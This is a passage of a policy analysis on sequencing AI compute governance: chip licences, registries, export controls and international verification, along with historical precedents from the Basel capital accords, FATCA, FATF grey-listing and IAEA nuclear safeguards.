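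Any layer would have to perform this sequence of tasks, which leaves open which layer comes first. One proposal gives each chip a budget of operations. Once the budget is used up, the chip stops or slows down until an authority renews its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body. The choice matters because if Washington issued the renewals for chips in Malaysia, it would have an export control that continued after delivery, whereas if a treaty body issued them, Washington would need that body's approval too.

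### What each layer has to hand over

Whatever order governments choose, each layer depends on things that another layer has to provide.

| From | To | What it has to supply | Designs that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | Export controls | Evidence that the buyer's country regulates its developers | Belfield; Trager and colleagues |
| National rules | International verification | Lists of clusters, chips and large training runs | Scher and colleagues |
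| Export controls | International verification | Secure hardware already installed in data centres | Petrie and colleagues |
| International verification | Export controls | A decision on whether a state complies | Belfield; Trager and colleagues |
| International verification | National rules | Evidence for changing the limits | Scher and colleagues; Al Ramiah and colleagues |

Records are the easiest thing to hand over, but national thresholds are too high to produce all the records an international agreement would need. They are set at 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU, or 10^26, as in California, and Belfield wants them to rise over time so that they cover only a few frontier developers. An agreement that tries to keep a particular ability out of reach needs thresholds that fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute that ability requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the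 requirement falls to a third each year. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement they propose, but governments would have no record of it under either the EU's threshold or California's. This gap will grow if national thresholds rise.

Chip records don't have this problem, because a list of who holds which chips is useful at any threshold. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. National authorities would see all of them, and international inspectors would check samples. These records would also help find secret government projects, whose chips probably passed through an ordinary supplier at some point. Belfield would have the supplier states and their companies run the registry, but his description of the phases doesn't cover how its records would reach the international agency. It is also unclear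 how the monthly export reports that BIS now receives would reach the agency.

Inspectors also need a legal right to enter a building. Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready to use, and the technique is, but he doesn't say which law would let inspectors into a private data centre. Trager and colleagues largely avoid the problem by having each government inspect its own companies while the international organisation audits the government. They prefer this because foreign inspectors at a leading developer might learn how to copy its models. This arrangement would probably be enough between allies, but it would require China and the United States to trust each other's regulators, which both would have reasons to doubt.

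Incentives are the hardest part of moving from export controls to international verification. Refusing to sell chips puts pressure on countries that import them, such as Malaysia or the Gulf states, but it gives the United States no reason to accept inspectors itself. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States, but Belfield doubts that America's East Asian allies could risk such a dispute, because they rely on American defence. The import restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose have a better chance of influencing Washington, because American AI companies want to sell abroad, but several large markets would have to adopt them together.

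Refusing to sell chips also punishes a state slowly. A state that already has 20,000 chips could complete about ten 100-day runs in three years while its hardware gradually fell behind. The threat is therefore better at deterring a state that wants to stay at the frontier for a decade than one that needs a single dangerous model.

### Is there time to build gradually?

The case for going step by step is that each step can begin with the tools and political support available at the time. Ansari points out that waiting for an ideal treaty would leave AI ungoverned while it is improving fastest. Belfield adds that stronger export controls keep open the option of a wider agreement without committing anyone to it.

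The argument against this is that some of the hardware takes a long time to build. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that count their own operations. These chips would need another 4 years to become common in data centres. Governments can require such a feature in every new chip only while a few firms and countries control manufacturing. Ansari thinks this control could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

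If development began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035. That is just too late for the pessimistic date but early enough for the optimistic one. If governments first spent three years completing national rules and export controls, the chips would be widespread between mid-2035 and January 2038. The plan would then work only if development was quick and the optimistic date was right.

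The two dates are rough scenarios, and other authors think there is more time. In 2024, Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips in the necessary numbers. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. The dates matter less for some designs than for others. If China's factories become competitive, a plan that relies on refusing to sell chips loses most of its power over China. An agreement that includes China could still cover those factories, although China would have less need for what the other side offered in return.

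Introducing new chips also doesn't remove the old ones. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year once the new chips went on sale, older chips would make up only about 6% of the total after four years, but there would be as many of them as before. Today's stock alone, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, is enough for 750 clusters like the one in Malaysia. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips instead of monitoring only new ones.

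Their agreement would start before new hardware is ready. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and security features would later replace some of their visits. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that manufacturers could add operating licences to existing chips through a software update within a year. They rate the licences' resistance to tampering as low, so this method might stop a company but probably not a government. They also report that limits on the connections between chips could be ready in under a year. But researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the communication speed it used to need, so those limits may stop working before the hardware that takes longer to develop is ready.

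Progress in algorithms may make the timetable more urgent than progress in factories does. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, it will fall by a factor of about 420 in the five and a half years that the fastest hardware schedule takes. A model that needs the 20,000-chip cluster for 100 days today could then be trained in the same time on fewer than 50 chips. No registry or satellite search would reliably find a cluster that small. This is a strong argument against waiting if an agreement is meant to keep today's most dangerous abilities from spreading, and it explains why Scher and colleagues would restrict research despite the harm to science. It matters less for rules that cover the most advanced models of the day, because the largest training runs will probably still need very large clusters.

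Petrie and colleagues have the tightest schedule because their path may need two generations of hardware. The first would satisfy customers and export controls, and the second would follow a design that rival states had approved. Even if the second design took no time to develop, four more years of deployment would bring the total to between nine and a half and twelve years. If work began in 2027, it would finish after both of Ansari's dates. Opening the first design to foreign experts before production could save some of that time, but the supplier states would have to share the design with China years before any agreement.

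Governments could shorten all of these schedules by funding the chip work now, whatever order they choose for the laws. The work needs funding before a treaty exists, and Petrie and colleagues hoped that export controls and the market for model security would create the demand. Without the AI Diffusion Rule, more of that demand has to come from customers, who will pay to keep their models secret but have little reason to pay for a processor that sends reports to a foreign inspector.

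## How did financial rules spread from national law to international review?

Governments have already moved financial rules from national law to international review. In finance, as with AI training compute, companies could move to countries with weaker rules, and those countries gained business by staying lax. Rules on bank capital, offshore tax evasion and money laundering all developed in a similar way. The United States passed a law, then made agreements with particular countries or put pressure on them. A wider group of countries then wrote a common standard, and officials from member states began to review each other's rules.

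| Step | Bank capital | Offshore tax evasion | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | International Lending Supervision Act, 1983 | Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, 2010 | Bank Secrecy Act, 1970 |
| Bilateral step | US-UK proposal, 1987 | Agreements with the US, from 2012 | US demands for bank records, from 1988 |
| International standard | Basel Accord, 1988 | Common Reporting Standard, 2014 | Financial Action Task Force recommendations, 1990 |

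### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the funding, mainly from shareholders, that can absorb losses. A bank with $100 of loans and $5 of capital is insolvent once it loses more than $5. More capital makes a bank safer, but it usually costs more than deposits, so a government that raises its capital requirement alone puts its banks at a disadvantage to foreign banks.

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The nine largest American banks had lent the region about 1.8 times their capital. Congress gave the International Monetary Fund (IMF) more money to deal with the crisis, and in the same package passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which became law on 30 November 1983. *History of the Eighties*, a study by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, explains that the act made regulators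 impose capital requirements on banks. According to GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, regulators also had to examine banks' exposure to risky countries and consider that exposure when judging the banks' capital.

The act had limited reach abroad. The US Code's *International Lending Supervision* chapter excludes foreign banks, except for any American branches and lending companies that a regulator chooses to include. Japanese banks, which held less capital, gained over a third of international lending during the 1980s. Congress had anticipated the problem and told the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

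On 8 January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal for measuring bank capital. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) gives its main aim as "the convergence of supervisory policies" among countries with major banking centres. Eight days later a British minister, Ian Stewart, called it "an important advance towards establishing common international standards" (Hansard, *International Banking Supervision*, 1987). Large international banks could not easily avoid New York and London, so other governments had to expect their banks to face the Anglo-American rule there anyway.

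They negotiated a common version in the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which is unrelated to the US export-control agency BIS. The committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988. The American agencies completed their rules the following year, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*.

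The accord weights each asset by its risk and requires:

capital ÷ (sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%

A bank might hold $40 billion in government bonds from rich countries, $20 billion in mortgages and $40 billion in company loans. These carry risk weights of 0%, 50% and 100%, so its risk-weighted assets are $50 billion and it needs $4 billion of capital. If it sells the bonds and lends the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to $90 billion and it needs $7.2 billion. The flat American rule of the mid-1980s, 5.5% of all assets, would have required $5.5 billion in both cases.

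### Did power or shared interest produce the accord?

In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), Ethan Kapstein writes that every supervisor wanted safer banks, but none wanted to put its own at a disadvantage. A common standard helped all of them, and he attributes the agreement on one to both the lessons of the debt crisis and the leadership of the United States and Britain.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians sought an international standard to solve a domestic problem. Voters wanted stricter rules after the debt crisis, but American banks objected that such rules would lose them business to foreign competitors. An international standard satisfied both by moving some of the cost onto foreign banks, especially in Japan. In their account, other governments had nothing to gain and agreed only after the United States had "used financial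 market power to eliminate the regulatory status quo".

In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), Beth Simmons expects the pressure needed to spread financial rules to depend on the subject. A dominant financial centre changes its own rules first, and other countries then decide whether they would benefit from copying them. They often benefit from copying bank capital rules, because lenders and trading partners prefer a well-capitalised bank. Money-laundering rules often bring no such benefit, because a country with weak controls can attract deposits, so the dominant centre has to use threats.

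The order of events in 1987 supports Oatley and Nabors, because the wider agreement came within a year of the Anglo-American proposal. Later events fit Simmons better, because more than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord and most had faced no direct threat. It is also unclear whether wealth moved in the direction Washington wanted. John Wagster (1996) studied share prices around the main announcements and found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32%, possibly because Japan had won the right to count 45% of its banks' unrealised profits on shares as capital. Market power seems to have brought governments to the negotiations but not to have determined what they agreed.

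Banks held more capital after the 1988 Basel accord. A Basel Committee working group led by Patricia Jackson reported in 1999 that the average capital ratio at large banks in the main industrial countries had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The group could not establish how much of this rise was due to the accord, because investors were also demanding stronger banks. It also found that banks had learned to reduce their measured risk by more than their actual risk.

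### Home and host supervisors

An international bank needs a supervisor as well as a standard. If a German bank has a branch in New York and a subsidiary in Singapore, Germany is the home country, and the United States and Singapore are the hosts. The Basel Committee first divided supervision between home and host countries in 1975, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left banks in New York waiting for payments.

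If a German bank opens a branch in the United States, the branch is legally part of the bank, so the German supervisor checks whether it is solvent and the American supervisor checks whether it has enough cash for its daily payments. If the bank opens a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary is a separate company, and Singapore supervises its solvency. Since 1983 the home supervisor has also had to examine the whole group's accounts together. The need for this became clear in 1982, when the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed with large debts in a Luxembourg company that neither country properly supervised.

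This division works only if the home supervisor is competent and can see the whole bank. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and did much of its business from London, so no single supervisor could see all of it. Regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991 after discovering massive fraud. The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards that let a host country restrict or refuse a bank whose home country could not supervise the whole group.

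The United States wrote a similar condition into law in 1991. Congress also ordered a report comparing foreign capital standards with the Basel Accord and American rules. The report, by the Federal Reserve (1992) and the Treasury, had to include guidelines for converting foreign banks' capital figures into American terms. Because a host country could still refuse foreign banks entry to its market, it could rely on foreign supervision without taking it on trust.

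### How the Basel Committee reviews national rules

The accord is not a treaty, and each government has to put it into national law. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has checked whether members do this on time and correctly. Its *RCAP on timeliness* (2025) dashboard shows which standards each member has adopted, using information the members supply. Teams of experts separately compare national rules with the Basel minimum, and the Committee publishes a report on each jurisdiction. These teams study the rules and leave national supervisors to inspect the banks.

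The reviews have produced corrections. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III, the revision that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The committee considered 32 of the flaws material, and members addressed most of the 98. But the committee has no penalty for a member that refuses to make corrections. In 2014 it gave the European Union the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", and European banks kept their access to foreign markets.

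The Basel Committee agreed the last major part of Basel III in December 2017 and originally set January 2022 as the start date. By the end of September 2025, around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions had the main credit-risk and operational-risk standards in effect, along with the output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models (Basel Committee, 2025). *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that as of March 2026 about 75% of members had carried out the outstanding reforms or soon would. This figure is probably lower because it seems to cover the whole package.

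The United States, which did much to bring about the first accord, still had no final rule for the last part of Basel III in September 2025. The Basel Committee has no information on Russia after September 2021. Reviewers can make such gaps public, but governments decide whether to close them.

### A tax threat aimed at banks

In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping American clients hide money from the tax authorities and paid $780 million. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010. Under the act, if a foreign bank refuses to identify its American customers and report their accounts to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), anyone who pays the bank certain income from the United States, such as interest and dividends, must withhold 30%.

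A bank that holds $1 billion of American bonds paying 4% receives $40 million a year in interest, so refusing to comply would cost it $12 million a year. The loss depends on the bank's American investments rather than its number of American customers, so even a bank with only a handful of American customers had a strong reason to comply or to close their accounts.

Many banks couldn't comply lawfully, because privacy or secrecy laws at home prevented them from sending customer data to a foreign government. In February 2012, the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom announced that they would solve this through agreements between governments, and the United Kingdom signed the first one that September. Under the most common model, banks report to their own country's tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. Switzerland and Japan chose a second model, in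 which banks report mostly to the IRS directly. More than 100 governments have made such agreements. Withholding began in July 2014, but by then most large banks had arranged to avoid it.

Other governments now had a system for collecting data on foreign customers and an obvious reason to use it themselves. They could also cite EU law, under which a member state that offered wider tax cooperation to an outside country could not refuse the same to another member. Luxembourg, for example, would find it difficult to give customer data to the United States while withholding it from Germany.

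The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Under the standard, a bank determines where each customer is resident for tax, identifies the people who control certain companies and trusts, and reports account balances and income to its tax authority every year. The tax authority then sends the data to each customer's country of residence, if the two countries exchange information. In October 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed an agreement to exchange data automatically, and the first exchanges took place in September 2017. In 2022, participating jurisdictions exchanged information on about 123 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion.

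The Common Reporting Standard has no withholding tax. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, a body linked to the OECD, reviews each member's laws and how well they work in practice. Governments exchange information under a tax convention because they need legal authority to send personal data abroad, but no treaty obliges every state to take part.

### What happened to offshore deposits?

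Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2014) studied earlier treaties under which tax havens answered individual requests for tax information. They found that account holders mostly moved deposits to havens with fewer treaties and brought little of the money home. Automatic exchange among many countries leaves account holders fewer havens to move their money to.

Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) estimated that the Common Reporting Standard reduced cross-border deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%. Pierce O'Reilly, Kevin Parra Ramirez and Michael Stemmer (2019), in a working paper for the OECD, found a 22% fall when automatic exchange began. The studies used different countries, periods and comparison groups. Both suggest a substantial effect, but neither shows how much tax governments recovered, because customers may have declared the money, spent it or moved it into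 property.

There is evidence of such a move under FATCA. Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle (2020) looked for Americans who had invested in their own country through accounts in tax havens. After the law, investment from havens in American shares fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion. They also found more investment in homes and artwork, which foreign banks did not have to report.

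The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. It sends some information to partners under its own agreements, but less than it receives. It generally does not supply account balances or identify the owners of foreign companies that hold accounts. Casi and colleagues found signs that deposits moved to the United States after other countries adopted the standard, which made accounts in those countries less useful to foreign tax evaders.

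FATCA was also expensive to run. Congress's tax staff had expected it to raise $8.7 billion over ten years, but the Treasury's inspector general reported in 2022 that the IRS had spent $574 million on it with limited enforcement results. Foreign banks paid for their own compliance checks. Some people who were American only by birth and had lived abroad since childhood found that banks no longer wanted them as customers.

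### The Financial Action Task Force

American rules against money laundering began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to negotiate access to foreign banks' records of large dollar cash deposits. If a country refused, its banks could lose access to the systems that settle dollar payments.

The following year the G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issued 40 recommendations in 1990. Among other things, they require states to make money laundering a crime and banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. FATF later extended the recommendations to cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. According to FATF, over 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to the standards, most of them through regional bodies.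 The commitment is political and does not rest on a treaty.

FATF checks countries through peer review, in which experts from other states assess a country's laws and enforcement. FATF (2022) separates the assessment into two parts. Technical compliance ratings, one for each of the 40 recommendations, show whether the required laws and institutions exist. Effectiveness ratings, for 11 outcomes, show whether those laws and institutions produce results.

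*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the timetable for a FATF review of a country. FATF's staff set the dates at least six months before the visit and confirm the team at least four months before. The team usually has about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing. The country has to prove its case by supplying laws, statistics and other evidence. The visit lasts about ten working days. Over at least the next 27 weeks, the team drafts its report, the country and outside reviewers comment, and the team and the country try to settle their disagreements. The plenary, a meeting of all the members, can change the wording and makes the final decision.

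The current round of reviews began in late 2025 and should take about six years, while earlier rounds took ten on average. Malaysia was among the first countries reviewed. The experts examine the government's system and do not audit individual banks. Banks check their customers every day, and national supervisors check the banks. A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers would divide the work in a similar way.

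### Onto the grey list and off it

FATF publishes two lists. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to correct them. The black list names high-risk countries for which FATF asks others to take protective measures. FATF asks for countermeasures against two of the countries on the black list, Iran and North Korea, but only for stricter customer checks on the third, Myanmar (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

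Under FATF's procedures for this round, a country enters the process that can lead to the grey list if at least 15 of its 40 legal ratings fall in the lower two of four grades, or if three of its ratings on six core recommendations do. A country also qualifies for poor results in practice, which means low ratings on at least six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate ratings on nine with at least two low.

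FATF actively reviews only some of the countries that qualify. Under a change FATF (2024) announced, it gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. A country under review usually has a year to make progress. If it makes too little, FATF agrees an action plan with the government, gets a commitment from senior politicians and adds the country to the list.

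To leave the grey list, a country must largely complete its plan and then pass an on-site visit. In June 2026 FATF's *grey list* (2026) recorded that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had largely completed their plans. Experts still had to visit to confirm that the reforms had begun and that political support would last. FATF removed all four on 30 October, after two years on the list for Côte d'Ivoire, three for Bulgaria and four for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, report that FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

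By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and jurisdictions and removed 85 of them, about three-quarters, from its lists after reforms, according to *Black and grey lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. This shows that governments finish their action plans, though some might have passed the same laws without being listed.

### What does a listing cost?

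FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to every customer in a grey-listed country, and it discourages them from cutting off whole groups of customers. Grey-listing still acts as a penalty because the EU and the United Kingdom use the list in their own rules (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025), and banks may decide that business with a listed country is no longer worth the trouble.

The best-known estimate of the damage is in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by IMF researchers Kida and Paetzold (2021). They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, the loss would be $1.9 billion in each quarter around the listing. Foreign direct investment, investment in shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 3.6% of GDP.

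The difficulty is to separate the listing from everything else that drives investors away. Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and growth forecasts, for 81 countries, of which FATF had listed 28. They used lasso, a form of regression that penalises complexity and so discards variables that add little. One lasso chose the variables that predicted capital inflows, and another chose those that predicted a listing. An ordinary regression then included both sets:

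capital inflow = effect of listing + selected controls + country and year effects

The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP. Kida and Paetzold counted three quarters on either side of the announcement as the listing period, and the estimate drops to 4.8% with one quarter on either side. Only about 0.7% of their observations involved a listing, so a few unusual cases could greatly affect the estimate. Inflows also recovered fairly quickly after the initial fall.

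Other studies find smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold review one that found little systematic effect on bank flows to 38 tax havens, and another that estimated that foreign direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. A study of messages between banks found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments.

Lagarda and Verastegui used data on 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and estimate that a listing reduces inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the example. They also compared flows just before and just after publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, but banks may react months earlier, when they learn that a review is going badly, so the total loss could be larger than these estimates. On present evidence,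 a listing probably reduces inflows, but 7.6% looks like the high end of the range.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the fall reversed after a country left the list, perhaps because banks that have closed accounts with each other are slow to reopen them. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

### Laws passed and results achieved

FATF has changed laws more than outcomes. In 2022 it reported that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76% of its recommendations in their laws, up from 36% in 2012. Results were much weaker, and a law-firm summary on JD Supra lists the main problems as poor awareness of risk outside the financial sector, ineffective rules on who owns companies, and weak investigation and prosecution. Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that controls on money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs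 more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, so these estimates are very rough, but the return would be poor even if they were off by a factor of ten.

A country can also roll back a law after receiving credit for it. In March 2024 FATF raised the United States' grade for transparency about company ownership from the lowest to the second-highest (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). Congress had required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. A year later the Treasury exempted domestic companies, and according to GAO it had not decided how to fill the resulting gap in ownership information. On 14 August 2026 a final rule made the exemption permanent, and the Treasury said it would delete the information that Americans had already submitted (Greenberg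 Traurig, *FinCEN final rule permanently ends beneficial ownership reporting requirements*).

FATF's procedures let the plenary ask a country to correct such a reversal. The United States also had a full evaluation under way in 2026, with a visit scheduled for March, discussion for October and publication for 2027, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*. But a return to the old grade on ownership would not by itself bring the country close to the grey list. It had eight ratings in the lower two grades after the 2024 upgrade, so the downgrade would make nine, and that test requires 15.

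### What gave the standards force, and who paid?

Each standard had force because banks could lose access to something they could hardly do without. Bank capital standards relied on access to New York and London, tax standards on income from American investments, and money laundering standards on the dollar payment system and relationships with large foreign banks. Governments could threaten a company's business without sending inspectors, and the company then pressed its own government to adopt the standard. This is why banks in countries with secrecy laws wanted agreements with Washington.

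The pressure from a grey-listing is hard to adjust. FATCA set its withholding tax at 30%, whereas nobody sets the cost of a grey-listing, which depends on how thousands of banks and investors react. FATF can ask them to treat each customer individually, but a bank that earns little from a small country may find it cheaper to stop doing business there.

Banks and their customers paid much of the direct cost of compliance, but not equally. Lall (2014) describes "intense distributional battles" over Basel II and III between large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks from emerging markets. Large banks can spread the cost of models, lawyers and lobbyists over far more business. Among countries, emerging and developing economies lost the most from grey-listing, and many of them had no seat in FATF when it wrote the original rules.

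The United States bore less of the pressure it applied to others. It demanded account data through FATCA while staying out of the Common Reporting Standard, and it withdrew its own reporting duty on company ownership while FATF was reviewing other countries' registers. Foreign banks need the dollar more than American banks need any market that another government controls. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, welcomed FATF's lighter treatment of poor countries but wanted it to apply "higher standards to the international financial centers" (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). Those centres include New York and London, and the US and British governments helped to found FATF and vote on its lists.

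## How did nuclear safeguards grow out of supply agreements?

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They began as a condition of sale in the 1950s, when the United States supplied reactors and fuel to countries that accepted American inspections. In the 1960s it began handing those inspections over to the IAEA. Most countries did not take on a general duty to account for all their nuclear material until the 1970s. In finance, by contrast, national law for domestic companies usually came first.

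### An agency with nothing to inspect

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to peaceful projects. The next year the United States amended its Atomic Energy Act to permit nuclear cooperation with other countries. According to an IAEA chronology, this led to a series of bilateral agreements. The first date from 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The IAEA notes that these agreements required safeguards, which the United States at first applied itself.

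The IAEA came into being in July 1957. Fischer, who had helped to negotiate its Statute, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that its founders disagreed so widely about safeguards that its first programme barely mentioned them. Uranium was plentiful, so few countries needed the agency's fuel, and Fischer recalls that other suppliers exported theirs under American safeguards, European ones or none at all. But a clause in the Statute that later proved important allowed the agency to apply safeguards, "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral ...". A supplier and a buyer could therefore transfer their inspections to the IAEA without negotiating a new treaty.

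IAEA inspectors stayed out of most of Western Europe for almost twenty years because Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, negotiated a 1958 agreement with the United States that let it inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, protested to Eisenhower, and the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that other regions might set up their own organisations to escape international inspection. But the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a stable Western Europe. The Soviet Union, which had hoped for some outside check on West Germany, lost its reason to help the IAEA and sided with India and other opponents of safeguards.

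In 1959, Japan became the first country to accept IAEA safeguards, which covered a research reactor and the uranium that Canada had in effect donated for it. Japan and Canada wanted to get the safeguards system started. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which runs the agency between annual conferences, approved the arrangement by 16 votes to 2. In 1961, the Board agreed on a first general safeguards system for reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, most of which were research reactors.

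Many governments were shocked at the idea of foreign inspectors, and the 1961 rules reflected their unease. The agency had to give at least a week's notice and name the inspectors. The state could reject any of them, choose the route they travelled and send its own officials along. The first inspection, in 1962, was of a small research reactor in Norway. The great powers and most of Europe were exempt, which made the other members more suspicious.

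### Handing over the inspections

In June 1963 the Soviet governor surprised the board by supporting safeguards, which he said his country had always regarded as the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the main reason was West Germany's growing nuclear industry. Relations with Washington had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had just learned the risks of supply without inspection from its experience with China. It had given China extensive help with nuclear weapons before the two countries fell out, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

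With Soviet support, the board extended the system to reactors of every size in 1964, to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. A reprocessing plant chemically separates plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from spent reactor fuel.

The United States, followed by Britain, now insisted on IAEA safeguards in every new or amended cooperation agreement, except with Euratom. According to Fischer, every American partner except Japan objected strenuously. They knew the American inspectors and got on well with them, but an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. Many agreements were due for amendment, however, and the partners still needed American fuel, so they agreed. In September 1963 Japan placed 13 American-supplied reactors and similar installations under IAEA safeguards. By mid-1970 the IAEA's board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states, covering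 78 reactors and four other plants. The annual safeguards budget was still only $1.3 million.

### Did US-Soviet agreements come first?

To support his plan to build AI governance in layers, Ansari writes that nuclear governance "began with bilateral US-Soviet agreements" and then expanded into the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). He doesn't say which agreements he means, and the dates don't support his claim. The hotline the two countries set up between their capitals in 1963 did not limit either side's weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of the same year included Britain, was open to other states and provided for no inspections. The first bilateral limits on American and Soviet weapons came in 1972, two years after the NPT entered into force. By then the IAEA was already inspecting reactors under dozens of supply agreements.

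The closer precedent for safeguards is therefore the agreement between a supplier and a buyer. The supplier had something the buyer needed, and inspectors visited only the buyer.

Ansari's account rightly includes the superpower cooperation that a history of supply agreements alone would miss. IAEA safeguards made slow progress until the Soviet Union changed its position, and the NPT depended on drafts that Washington and Moscow had agreed on. Supply agreements got inspectors into individual plants, but extending inspection to everything a country owned required the two rivals to cooperate. They agreed to inspections of third countries but did not open their own weapons programmes to each other.

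### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and, in return, may share in peaceful nuclear technology. Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* quotes Article III, under which each of these other members "undertakes to accept safeguards" set out in an agreement with the IAEA. The article also forbids all members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards on it.

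The old system covered particular reactors or shipments, but the new one had to cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. A committee of 48 states designed it in eight months. The hardest question was whose figures to trust. Japan wanted the IAEA to check only that each government was operating its controls properly, similar to a FATF review of a country's banking supervision. The United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted that inspectors also take their own measurements. The committee's final text, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971, requires each state to run a national accounting system and lets the IAEA independently verify that system's findings.

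In return, industrial countries won a concession that limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. For any other access, the agency needed a special inspection, which required either the state's agreement or a decision by the board that the inspection was urgent and essential. This limit on access later mattered a great deal in Iraq.

The first of these comprehensive safeguards agreements, with Finland, took effect in February 1972. The agreements with Euratom and Japan took much longer. Five Euratom members, including West Germany, refused to ratify the treaty until they knew what inspection would involve, and at first they wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's own inspectors. The compromise let both organisations inspect, with a protocol to avoid duplication. Japan then demanded equal treatment. Fischer, a senior IAEA official at the time, calls the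 technical justification for these special terms "a convenient fiction", since the terms were meant to get Germany and Japan to ratify. Both agreements came into force in 1977, seven years after the treaty did.

The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Each has a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA select facilities to inspect from those the state offers. In 2024 the five countries had a total of ten selected facilities.

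### From one reactor to the whole country

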